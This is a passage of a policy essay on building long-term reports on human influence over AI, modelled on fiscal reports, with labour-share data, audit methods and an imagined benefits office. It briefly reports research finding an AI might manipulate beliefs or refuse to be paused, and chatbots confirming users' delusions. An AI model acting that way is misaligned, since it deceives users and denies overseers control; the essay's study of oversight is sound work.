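Even if councils do improve budgets, these studies cannot show that long-term reports are the reason. Councils also check the yearly budget, estimate the cost of policies and tell the public when a government is breaking its rules, and British experience suggests that politicians care far more about that work. In Australia and New Zealand, treasuries write the long-term reports, so a comparison of countries with and without councils leaves those reports out. The studies also measure outcomes such as compliance with a three-year rule, which is weak evidence about debt in the 2060s.

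Few studies have evaluated the long-term reports, and most of those assess the quality of the projections. A convincing test of the reports' influence would need many countries that began publishing at different times, and decades of later budgets from each, but too few countries have published for long enough.

### Four explanations of success

Denmark is a better answer to Lord Prentis's question than Britain after 1945. It was running a large budget surplus when it linked its pension age to life expectancy in 2006, shortly after an official commission had published long-term projections. Canada may be another. In 1995 the chief actuary of its public pension plan projected that the plan's reserves would run out in 2015. Two years later the federal government and most of the provinces agreed to raise contributions from under 6% of earnings to 9.9% by 2003. Canada's recent serious trouble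 with its federal debt probably helped, but the pension plan's reserves were still expected to last almost twenty years.

Governments have therefore corrected the path of a pension scheme without a crisis. None of these cases involved correcting a whole national budget on the scale Britain needs. Even linking the British state pension to earnings would close less than a fifth of the fiscal gap.

The table compares the cases on four possible explanations of success. A "cheap" remedy in the table is one that takes little from current voters.

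| Case | Near deadline | Automatic rule | Agreement between parties | Cheap remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1983 | Yes | Weak | Yes | Partly | Higher taxes, pension age of 67 |
| US, 1984–2026 | Not until recently | Weak | No | Available | No major reform |
| Sweden, 1990s | No, but a recession | Yes | Yes | Partly | New scheme, still in balance |
| Canada, 1997 | No | As a backstop | Most governments | No | Higher contributions |
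| Denmark, 2006 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pension age of 70 by 2040 |
| Australia, 2009 | No | No | No formal agreement | Yes | Pension age of 67 |
| New Zealand, since 2006 | No | No | No | Available | Pension age still 65 |

A near deadline clearly helped Congress act in 1983, but Denmark, Canada and Australia acted without one. Waiting for a deadline also gives up most of the advantage of an early warning. In 1983 Congress had to take money from existing pensioners within months. Politicians can move a deadline too, as Congress did twice before 1983. Congress could move it again in 2032 by borrowing to pay pensions, which would protect pensioners but add to the national debt.

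Automatic rules can explain why a reform lasts, but not why a government acts in the first place, because somebody has to vote for the rule. Under the Danish rule, a politician who wants to stop an increase has to make the first move, whereas in New Zealand it is the one who wants an increase. But governments have weakened most of these rules when they began to hurt, and some of the most expensive policies are also automatic, such as Britain's triple lock, which raises spending.

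Warnings have led to action most consistently when the main parties agreed on what to do. They agreed in Sweden and Denmark, and in the American deal of 1983, but not in New Zealand or in the United States after 1984. David Miles told the Lords committee that when a government raises taxes or cuts services, another party will always tell voters that the people in power are incompetent and that none of it is necessary. A party that has signed the agreement can't easily say this. Miles recommended that governments be honest with the public about the risks, but the American record suggests that honesty about the size of the problem is not enough.

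The agreement also has to bind people who can deliver votes. The American commission of 2001 was unanimous, but no reform followed. In 1983 the commission failed, but a deal still succeeded because Reagan and O'Neill backed it. This reasoning may be circular, since parties may agree only on reforms that are already fairly easy. But Sweden's reform was difficult, since the Social Democrats gave up a pension scheme that many people regarded as their greatest achievement.

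Governments in almost every country seem more likely to act on a warning when the remedy places little burden on people now, though Canada acted even though its remedy charged current workers and employers more. Raising the pension age can keep that burden small if parliament votes for it long before it takes effect. But a small immediate burden is not sufficient. In New Zealand, Bill English's proposal to raise the pension age would have spared everyone over about 45, and the next government still dropped it.

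There are few remedies of this kind for health care, because a parliament cannot hold down health costs by setting a figure now for 2045. The successes in pensions are therefore a poor guide to whether governments would act on warnings about health spending, the largest item in the British projection.

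## Choosing what to measure when the risk is loss of human influence

Human influence has no agreed measure, unlike debt and pensions, where politicians who put off action rarely disputed the basic figures. But long-term fiscal reports already include one relevant figure, the share of a state's revenue that comes from its citizens' work.

### What a fall in wages would do to the state

In the OBR's AI scenario, wages and salaries fall to 20% of GDP by 2075-76 instead of staying at 40%, and profits take their place. GDP itself does not change, so the lost revenue follows from the average tax rates on wages (46%) and profits (27%):

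lost tax = 20% of GDP × (46% − 27%) = 3.8% of GDP

Taxes, excluding other government revenue, would fall from about 38% of GDP to about 34%. By 2075-76 the yearly loss would be as large as Britain's existing fiscal gap. Laura Gardiner told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that AI was probably as important as ageing for the future of the tax base.

The OBR does not predict this outcome, and a halving of wages is at the upper end of what economists have modelled. The labour share stayed stable when computers arrived. If AI takes over people's tasks, more income goes to the owners of AI. If AI makes workers more productive, wages and profits both rise, and the effect on the labour share is unclear. New kinds of work for people would raise the share. In November 2025 the OBR estimated that over ten years AI could replace the work of about 10% of the British labour force and assist another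 30%.

Kulveit and colleagues see a political danger in such a shift as well as a fiscal one. They argue that states have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. States that needed skilled workers paid for schools, and those that needed motivated armies extended political rights. The researchers compare these with rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Their governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the public, and people who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics.

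The OBR's figures allow a rough measure of how much the state depends on its citizens' work. In the baseline, taxes on wages raise 18.4% of GDP (46% of 40%), which is about 48% of all tax. In the AI scenario they raise 9.2% of GDP, or 27% of all tax. A government could recover the lost revenue, 3.8% of GDP, by taxing profits more heavily, but taxes on wages would then supply only 24% of the total, reducing the state's dependence on its citizens' work even further. Kulveit and colleagues similarly argue that taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would protect living standards but make people dependent on the state, giving it leverage over them.

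Still, the source of a state's taxes is only a clue to who influences it. Norway has drawn large revenues from oil for decades and remains a democracy. The calculation also leaves out VAT, which people pay largely out of their wages, and it does not show who owns the companies that earn the profits. A stable share of tax from wages would not prove that people still had influence, since they could keep their jobs and salaries while merely approving whatever an AI system recommended.

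### Metrics for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose a range of metrics, but describe most in only a few words. For each metric, the table adds a workable definition, a possible data source, and one way the metric could mislead.

| Metric | Workable definition | Possible data source | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | | | |
| Labour share | Pay and benefits of all workers as a percentage of output | National accounts | It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI |
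| AI share of GDP | Value added by AI, whether firms buy it or run their own | Company accounts and a new business survey | It can shrink when AI gets cheaper |
| Corporate decisions by AI | Share of hiring, lending and purchasing decisions above a set value in which AI chose the outcome | Audits of randomly chosen company records | A manager may sign without reading |
| Unsupervised AI spending | Payments that an AI system makes without a person approving each one | Banks and payment companies | It includes routine purchases within a tight budget |
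| Wealth in AI-heavy industries | Share of total company value in firms with very few workers for their revenue | Stock exchanges and annual reports | Share prices reflect hopes as well as present power |
| **Culture** | | | |
| Human-made content | Share of viewing and reading time that goes to works made mainly by people | Audience panels and platform records | Mixed human and AI work is hard to classify |
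| Relationships with AI | Share of adults who turn to AI every week for company or personal advice | Repeated population surveys | Frequent use need not change anyone's decisions |
| How culture spreads | Share of news and recommendations that people get through AI | Audience panels | Algorithms chose much of this before today's AI |
| AI's power to persuade | Change in opinion after a conversation with AI, compared with one with a person | Randomised experiments | Effects may differ in ordinary life |
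| **State** | | | |
| Complexity of legislation | Share of readers who can correctly say what a new law requires | Tests on published laws | Laws were hard to read before AI |
| AI in government, courts and security | Share of individual decisions that AI drafted or made | Public registers and audits | Help with paperwork looks the same as control |
| Effectiveness of democracy | How often policy changes after majority opinion does | Polls matched with laws and budgets | AI may have changed the opinion first |

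The AI share of GDP is hard to measure. National accounts divide income mainly between labour and capital, so an AI system's earnings fall in the same category as an office building's. Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to count AI separately, but a separate count based on money could still mislead. Suppose an AI company handles 10 million insurance claims at £1 each, then 50 million the following year at 10p each. Its revenue would halve from £10 million to £5 million, so the measure would show AI becoming less important even though it was doing five times as much work.

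Security may be the area where data matter most and are hardest to get. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, so even a dictator has to avoid antagonising them. A state that automated their work could keep its elections and courts while needing far fewer people who might refuse. A report could count the people a government needs to run its surveillance or break up a protest, but governments keep most of that information secret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they had already given up their authority. The paper recommends research on a formal definition, and suggests that studies following systems over time might detect the loss early.

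### What has happened to the labour share

The labour share has some of the best data of any metric in the table. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 52.8% in the United States in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026).

The US labour share has recently fallen faster than usual. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows it 1.8% lower in the second quarter than a year earlier and 1.6% lower in the third. These are percentage changes, so the share fell by a little under one percentage point in a year, about twice the average pace since 2000. The faster fall is consistent with AI starting to replace workers, but about ten of the eleven points of decline since 2000 occurred before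 mid-2025, and GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker trade unions and globalisation. In Britain, where firms can buy much the same AI, the OBR describes the labour share as broadly stable since the mid-1980s.

The latest figures are also provisional. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported the American share for the first quarter of 2026 as 54.1%, but statisticians later revised it to 53.7%. The revision was about as large as the average yearly fall since 2000, so a single quarter's figure is weak evidence on its own.

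Different definitions cause more confusion than revisions do. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may be the first year since 1929 in which American workers get less than half of national income. That figure covers employees in the whole economy, while the 52.8% covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed. Kulveit and colleagues cite another American series, which has stayed at around 60% for over a century. The British labour share is about 55% if it includes employers' social contributions and income from self-employment, but the OBR's AI scenario starts from 40% because it counts only wages and salaries. Anyone tracking the labour share as a sign of human influence would have to choose one definition in advance and keep to it, because otherwise they could find a series to support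 almost any conclusion.

### How people defer to AI in conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked directly for lost influence in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not truly their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they mainly measured the potential for these harms. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's delusion, or a user trusted only Claude to say what was right. Other users repeatedly asked it for messages to send to a romantic partner and appeared to use them word for word.

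One Claude model removed conversations that were unlikely to be relevant, such as purely technical ones, but it also wrongly removed slightly more than a tenth of the relevant ones. A stronger model then rated the potential for each harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. Two people choosing among the four levels at random would come that close 62.5% of the time, so the result is less impressive than it sounds.

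| What the researchers found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute personal crisis | about 0.3% |
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the harms: | |
| – in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
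| – in conversations about health and wellness | about 5% |
| – in conversations about software development | under 1% |

Severe cases are rare, but a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 cases a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kinds of users who leave ratings may have changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than they did other conversations. A customer satisfaction survey could therefore show people becoming happier with AI while they were giving up more of their own judgement.

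The study provides little evidence about influence over institutions. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and had one of the lowest rates, because few programming decisions involve the user's personal values. But a programmer who lets AI design a bank's lending system may hand over far more influence than someone who asks it to write a love letter. Researchers would need records from inside companies and public bodies to track that kind of loss.

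### Using AI and losing influence

Data on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are weaker still. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and British government departments publish records of some of the algorithmic tools they use. These sources count users and tools but do not measure how many decisions people have handed over to AI. A firm counts as an AI user whether its staff use AI to tidy up emails or its agents choose and pay suppliers.

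Even a count of decisions would need care. Suppose a company lets AI agents make the smallest 95% of its purchases, which account for 5% of its spending. A useful survey would cover both percentages, what the agents may do without approval, and who can stop them.

Heavy use of AI does not necessarily mean a loss of influence. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where they want because they have satellite navigation. Conversely, someone who never uses AI can lose influence if their employer, bank and local council all rely on it.

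*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people keep meaningful influence over an AI system if they can, through suitable institutions, shape its important objectives, challenge its decisions and change the arrangements that govern it. They do not have to supervise its every action or understand every part of it. An auditor could turn this criterion into four questions: can people understand a decision, contest it, reverse it, and replace the system that made it?

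A council might use AI to decide who gets a disabled parking permit, with an official approving each decision. If the official accepts 98% of the AI's recommendations, either the AI is nearly always right or the official isn't checking. To find out, an auditor could add 100 deliberately wrong recommendations to the official's normal work and correct them before any letters went out. An official who catches 80 of them understands the decisions well enough to oversee them, while one who catches five is approving decisions without overseeing them.

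The number of appeals doesn't reliably show whether people can contest a decision. Few appeals could mean that applicants are satisfied, that they don't know they can appeal, or that they have given up. The auditor could ask experienced staff to reconsider a random sample of refusals without seeing the AI's answer. If they found that 10% of the refusals were wrong, but only 1% of refused applicants had won an appeal, nine-tenths of the mistakes would have gone uncorrected.

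To measure how quickly decisions can be reversed, the auditor would record how long it took to grant a permit that had been wrongly refused, and how long the council needed to change a rule that the system was applying. Decisions that can't be undone, such as an arrest or a sale to a buyer who has disappeared, need stronger checks beforehand.

The council could also switch the system off for a week to see how many applications its staff could handle. Staff who no longer do a task gradually lose the ability to do it, but nobody knows how quickly this would happen across a government. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes that institutions lose 8% of their capacity a year, partly on the basis of research into outsourcing, and tests rates from 3% to 15%. If the losses compounded, an institution would lose half its capacity in about eight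 years at 8%, 23 years at 3% and four years at 15%. Regular trials without AI would replace this assumption with evidence. Finally, the council should check whether it could move to another supplier, which may be difficult in a market as concentrated as British cloud computing.

A system can fail one of these tests harmlessly. Few airline passengers understand how a plane works, but regulators can ground it. It is more worrying when people cannot contest or reverse an important decision and cannot replace the system that made it. An auditor should also report the results for each group separately, because they can differ. The council's leaders, for example, might be able to change the system whenever they like, while applicants have no effective way to challenge it.

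### Why a single index would hide too much

Public debate about debt benefits from having one main number. A single index of human influence would be easier to report than a dozen metrics and might attract the kind of attention that headroom against the fiscal rules gets.

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where they have strong influence. They say that it shows only a direction and that nobody has calibrated it, so a score of 0.6 does not mean twice as much influence as 0.3. The scale also does not show which decisions people can still challenge or how influence is distributed among them. It could not distinguish a society in which everyone had a modest say from one in which a few company owners decided everything.

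*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) goes further towards a mathematical definition, but only for one person who receives messages from an AI adviser. It sets four conditions for a good measure of power. The measure must rely on the person's actual goals rather than guesses about what they might want. It must capture the ability to change outcomes, so that someone who is just lucky does not count as powerful. It must give the adviser a score of exactly zero if its messages have no effect. And it must allow subtraction, so that disempowerment is what the person could have attained at the start minus what they actually attain.

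The condition about luck is useful for any report on human influence, because it rules out income and life satisfaction as measures of power. But the method depends on the person having a single, consistent set of goals. A country has millions of people who want different things, and a change that gives some of them more power may take it from others.

An index for a whole country would also have to combine unlike quantities. Suppose people's influence scores 0.8 in each of three areas, the economy, culture and the state, and later scores 1.0 in the first two and 0.4 in the third. An equally weighted average would stay at 0.8 even though people's influence over the state had halved.

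| Method of combining the scores | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Cube root of the three scores multiplied together | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Lowest score | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Government debts can be added together because they are all amounts of money, but votes, wages and cultural influence have no common unit. Whoever chose the formula for a single index of human influence would therefore largely determine the result. If people's influence over the state halved, the index could show no change, a small fall or a collapse. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that losses in one system spread to the others, the system with the lowest score deserves the most attention, and an average would hide that score.

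A single score would also combine how much influence people have now with how easily they could regain it, which Sienicki and Sienicki treat as separate questions. A country that had delegated a great deal but could take it back within a month would be in less danger than one that had delegated less but could not take it back.

A small set of indicators would avoid most of these problems. The seven below cover the current level of human influence and the chance of restoring it.

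| Indicator | What it tracks | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | People's economic leverage | UK about 55%, US 52.8% |
| Share of tax that comes from wages | The state's dependence on people's work | UK about 48%, from the OBR's baseline |
| Share of important decisions AI makes without individual approval, by number and value | Delegation | No national figure |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Understanding | No national figure |
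| Share of wrong decisions that people successfully challenge, and the time to reverse them | Ability to contest and reverse | No national figure |
| Time needed to replace an AI system with another supplier or with staff | Ability to replace | No national figure |
| Share of AI conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | Deference in private life | 0.076%, for one chatbot in one week |

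Some of these figures will probably move in opposite directions, and readers will have to decide which changes matter most. An index would spare them that decision, but it would hide the conflicting changes. The four indicators without data are the ones that most directly test control over AI. The trials without AI should start first, because they need a baseline measured while staff can still do the work themselves.

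## Drafting a report on human influence, and where the fiscal model does not fit

No government appears to publish a long-term report on human influence. The draft below applies each part of a fiscal report, in order, to the question of how much people will still be able to decide without AI if the rules on what AI may decide stay the same. Ideas from published work appear with the name of their source. The rest is original to this reference, including an imaginary benefits office and all its figures.

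### Remit and author

A law would mainly require the author to examine whether people could still run, correct and replace the AI systems that important institutions depend on. This is narrower than the hypothesis of Kulveit and colleagues, which also covers culture and the whole economy, but a duty to report on "human influence" in general would be too vague to enforce. The author could start with public services, courts, payments and energy, and publish wider indicators such as the labour share alongside its findings on these.

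The International AI Safety Report is a precedent for appointing an independent author before governments agree on policy. The UK Government says 30 nations agreed at the Bletchley AI Safety Summit to develop it. Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to deliver the report and supplied a secretariat until a permanent international host could be found. But the report summarises existing research, and no research covers how many cases a particular office could decide without AI. The author of a report on human influence would therefore need the OBR's power to demand information.

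METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. The reason is understandable, but outsiders cannot check METR's conclusions. Whoever writes a report on human influence should therefore have a legal right to publish the evidence, with a narrow exception for harmful secrets. They should also list any important evidence they cannot discuss, as METR did.

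### A baseline of unchanged delegation policy

"Unchanged policy" could mean that AI's share of decisions stays fixed, or that the rules stay fixed while AI's share grows. The second meaning is more useful. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes people's skill, their dependence on AI, and how much work they hand over to it. A rule directly affects only how much work they hand over, so the same rule can produce different behaviour as skill and dependence change.

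Suppose a benefits office lets AI decide any type of case in which it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. AI takes over the simplest third of cases. The staff then get less practice and make more mistakes in similar cases, so those go to AI as well. Each transfer improves decisions at the time but also widens the gap in skill that justifies the next one.

The office starts with 1,000 staff who can decide cases without AI. It loses 10% of them a year and hires nobody, because its managers expect AI to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment: firms and individuals stop investing in skills that they expect machines to replace, even before the machines can do so. The projection resembles the one for government debt:

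staff this year = staff last year × 0.9 + newly trained staff

The office needs 500 of these staff to keep running during an AI outage. Its coverage ratio is the number it has divided by the number it needs, and this should not fall below 1.

| Year | Staff able to decide without AI | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 810 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 656 | 1.31 |
| 5 | 590 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 531 | 1.06 |
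| 7 | 478 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 349 | 0.70 |
| 12 | 282 | 0.56 |

Counting staff may overstate the office's ability to work without AI, because people who stay can also lose skill. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) proposes measuring skill with randomised probe tasks. In this office, staff would decide a random sample of cases without AI. If the tests showed that everyone's productivity without AI was falling by 5% each year, the office would fall below the equivalent of 500 of its original staff in year 5 instead of year 7.

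Results achieved with AI would not give the same warning. In the paper's theoretical model, delegating to AI can bring better results at first and worse ones later, once people have missed too much practice. A more capable AI can prolong the apparent gains while also making it easier for people to end up with little skill.

### Scenarios

The Government Office for Science's five AI scenarios for 2030 are a suitable starting point because the office intended them as a shared baseline for British departments and left out any policy response by the UK government. AI is about equally capable in two of the scenarios, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", but people remain "in the loop" for most tasks only in the first, so capability alone does not determine how much people delegate.

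The scenarios have no probabilities and stop at 2030, apart from brief remarks on the following decade. Anyone drafting a report on human influence would have to extend them and work out figures for each institution. For the benefits office, the most important figure to vary is the rate at which it loses staff.

| Staff lost each year | First year below 500 | Latest year to start training | Recruits a year to hold 500 |
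|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 12 | 25 |
| 10% | 7 | 5 | 50 |
| 20% | 4 | 2 | 100 |

Because training takes two years, doubling the loss rate from 10% to 20% cuts the time before training has to start from five years to two. The report should also include a scenario in which the public turns against AI and the office takes work back from it, because the office would then need more trained staff than in the baseline.

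### The register entry

The UK Government could add the risk to its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The guidance for that analysis suggests tracing consequences over two to three years, three to five years, and five to twenty years. In year 4, the entry might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The office cannot decide claims without AI |
| Cause | Staff leave and the office does not replace them |
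| Present level | 656 trained staff, compared with 500 needed |
| Projection | 478 in three years, 387 in five, 80 in twenty |
| Time to rebuild | Up to one year to approve and recruit, then two to train |
| Connected risks | Other services with the same AI supplier would fail at the same time and could not lend staff |
| Owner | The office's chief executive, who answers to the minister |
| Treatment | Train 50 people a year |
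| Trigger | Recruit if the projection for three years ahead is below 500 |
| Status | Trigger reached |

The entry has no likelihood score for the decline in staff because the decline is already happening. The trigger uses a projection three years ahead because a response could take that long. In year 3, the projection for year 6 is 531, so the office can wait. In year 4, the projection for year 7 is 478, which leaves the office a year to recruit before training has to begin.

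### The stress test

For a stress test, also suppose that 10,000 claims arrive each week and each trained person can decide 20 a week without AI, so 500 people can just keep up. In the first test, the AI is unavailable for four weeks. In the second, the office discovers that the AI has been applying a rule wrongly for 13 weeks and switches it off. Staff then have to recheck 130,000 decisions while handling new claims, and each recheck takes as long as a new decision.

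| Year | Unprocessed claims after a four-week outage | Time to correct 13 weeks of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 13 weeks |
| 5 | None | 72 weeks |
| 7 | 1,760 | Never, without AI or more staff |
| 10 | 12,080 | Never, without AI or more staff |
| 12 | 17,440 | Never, without AI or more staff |

With slightly fewer than 500 staff, a short outage causes only a small backlog, so falling below the minimum is a warning rather than a sudden failure. But 500 is too few for the second test, because the staff would have no time left for rechecking. Correcting the errors within a year would take 625 people, and the office falls below that number in year 5. Ministers should therefore decide which failures they want the office to be able to handle before they set a minimum.

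### The cost of acting later

At 500 staff, the office loses 50 a year, so it needs 50 recruits a year to stay at that size. If their training starts in year 5, the first class brings the total to 528 in year 7, and it then falls gradually towards 500. If the same programme starts a year later, the office has 480 trained staff in year 8. The total then rises towards 500 but never reaches it, unless the first class has about 70 people instead of 50.

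If the office waits until year 10 to start training, only 282 of its original staff will be left when the first trainees qualify in year 12. To fill the gap, the first class would need 218 people, and 349 experienced staff would have to teach them and do any other work that requires their skills. In year 5, 590 experienced staff would have been available to teach a class of 50.

The early programme is more expensive in some respects, because it trains 300 people by year 12, compared with 218 in the late one, and pays them for longer. If the AI never fails, waiting saves money. But waiting also leaves five years, from year 7 to year 11, in which the office could not fully cope with an outage. The report should show both the extra expense and the risk, because a minister could reasonably accept the risk for a service whose delays harm nobody seriously, but not for one that pays people's rent.

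### The duty to respond

The report would end with a numbered list of the triggers reached, like the list of pressures suggested for the OBR, and the minister would have three months to answer each point. The Treasury has a year to answer the OBR, but a year here would use up all the time the benefits office has to approve and recruit its first class.

If the minister did not answer, the office would have to start recruiting. As with Denmark's pension age, a politician who wanted to stop the programme would have to do so openly. The programme also needs funding. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, by Subramanyam Sahoo, proposes constitutionally protected prevention budgets that only a supermajority could change. A training fund fixed for several years would be a more modest version.

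Sahoo also warns of "legitimacy laundering". Officials might let people register objections to AI decisions, cite the register as proof of human control, and then delegate even more, although other AI systems review the objections and almost none succeed. To guard against this, the report should include how often challenges succeed and how many a person has examined. Each report should also start with progress on the promises made in the last response.

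### Where the fiscal model does not fit

Human influence has no common unit like money. Sienicki and Sienicki see the same problem in comparing AI's capabilities with people's capacity to control it, which requires common definitions for a particular assessment. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) constructs a total for human power, based on people's ability to attain a wide variety of goals. But the paper does not investigate people's power over one another, which is central to politics. It also finds that an AI system told to raise the total might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. The coverage ratio is more limited but safer, because each institution can define its own minimum. The report's author should name the institutions with ratios below 1 and publish how many there are, but should not average the ratios, since spare staff in a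 tax office cannot run a court.

A government's deficit adds a known amount to its debt, but there is no equation for how much influence citizens lose when AI drafts a law. Staff numbers can be calculated in the way debt can, as the benefits office example shows. For skill, *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* suggests estimating the rates of decline and adaptation from repeated measurements. The report's author could then project a range for skill, but should present political influence as a set of indicators without a fifty-year projection.

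There are also few past cases to learn from. Kulveit and colleagues propose studying similar dynamics in earlier technological transitions. Outsourcing is a closer comparison, because a government that hands a service to a contractor may lose the ability to run it. Even so, the report's author should prefer new evidence to any analogy. For example, forty benefits offices could draw lots to decide which twenty would keep practising without AI, and the report could compare the two groups' skills after three years.

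Investors eventually charge a careless government more interest on its debt. An office that stops training people faces no similar penalty, and it saves money every year until something goes wrong. Lawmakers would have to create a penalty, for example by forbidding an office with a ratio below 1 from handing over more types of cases. Kulveit and colleagues propose broader measures, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and progressive taxes on AI revenue, partly to subsidise human participation. They concede that such measures sacrifice value and so give people a reason to evade them. They also expect the measures to work much less well if only some countries adopt them, and to serve mostly as stopgaps.

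The fiscal gap formula assumes that a government can always correct its finances later by paying more, but an ability, once lost, may be impossible to rebuild. Suppose the benefits office waits until year 10 and can then spare a tenth of its experienced staff as trainers. If each trainer takes two trainees a year, the office gets back above 500 in year 17, after a decade below it. If each takes only one, new staff just replace those who leave, and the total settles at about 317 unless trained people come from elsewhere. The best remedy is to set the trigger by the time needed to rebuild and to keep a reserve of trainers. Sienicki and Sienicki's test for permanent disempowerment also requires that people have lost every realistic way of restoring their influence, and delegation alone does not meet it.

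The report's drafters would probably use AI themselves. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that Claude and ChatGPT helped them write and edit their paper. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an economic distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even when a manager signs the decision. The drafters should therefore write their own list of risks before they consult AI, and have people reproduce the main projections without it, which is realistic for calculations as simple as those above.

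They would also have a practical reason to do so. METR recently asked AI models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of their designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI may soon get better at such work, which would improve the report but make its authors more dependent on AI.

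The speed of AI progress may be the hardest problem. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), finds that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. Length here means the time skilled people need for a task, and most of the tasks involve software. At that rate, task length grows tenfold between annual reports. The Treasury took nine months to reply to the OBR's 2024 report. If a government took that long to reply to a report on human influence, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown almost sixfold in the meantime.

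In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's calculations to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put yearly growth between roughly eightfold and thirteenfold. The task lengths were less certain, and one kind of error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But at the present rate of growth, an error of that size changes when AI reaches a given level by only about four months. Uncertainty about the exact level is therefore a poor reason to postpone preparations that take years.

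Even when AI can complete longer tasks, an office also needs legal authority, working software and public consent to delegate them. The author could publish the full report once a year, update a few figures every quarter, and issue a special notice when an institution planned to hand over an important type of decision. The notice matters most because training a benefits officer takes two years however fast AI improves, so the author has to examine plans for delegation before they take effect.

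### Would people simply let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of society, and that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse. In their account, people are onlookers, although people have often organised against technologies that threatened their work. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for rules on AI. Professionals threatened by AI may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were.

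He also doubts that AI will spread evenly. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, so a loss of influence in one might not happen in the others. He expects developments to diverge, reverse or change abruptly.

This is a strong objection to any single smooth projection, and a good reason to include the scenario in which the benefits office takes work back. It is less convincing as reassurance, because Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted it. Governments might also suppress the unrest and strengthen the existing order. If resistance came in year 12, it would not restore the trained staff the benefits office had lost.

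His argument also applies to the report itself. People respond to predictions, as when depositors who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause its failure. A warning about lost influence could lead to action that prevents the loss. But a projection that AI will do nearly all benefits work by 2040 could discourage young people from training for that work, and so come true. The author should always publish the baseline next to a scenario in which the office keeps recruiting.

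### Delegation as a choice

Other researchers question whether delegation is a loss. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that the amount of oversight and human involvement should depend on the task. Where mistakes are serious, close monitoring can make AI more expensive than employing a person, so people would keep some work for economic reasons. On this view, institutions can choose which tasks to delegate.

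Delegation can also help people cooperate. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a model of a game in which players must each give something up to avoid a shared disaster. Players could act for themselves or choose a ready-made AI agent to act for them, and choosing the agent was most beneficial in the long run. According to the paper, high inequality may keep people from adopting such agents even where they would help most. The game's rules are also fixed, whereas companies and governments can change theirs.

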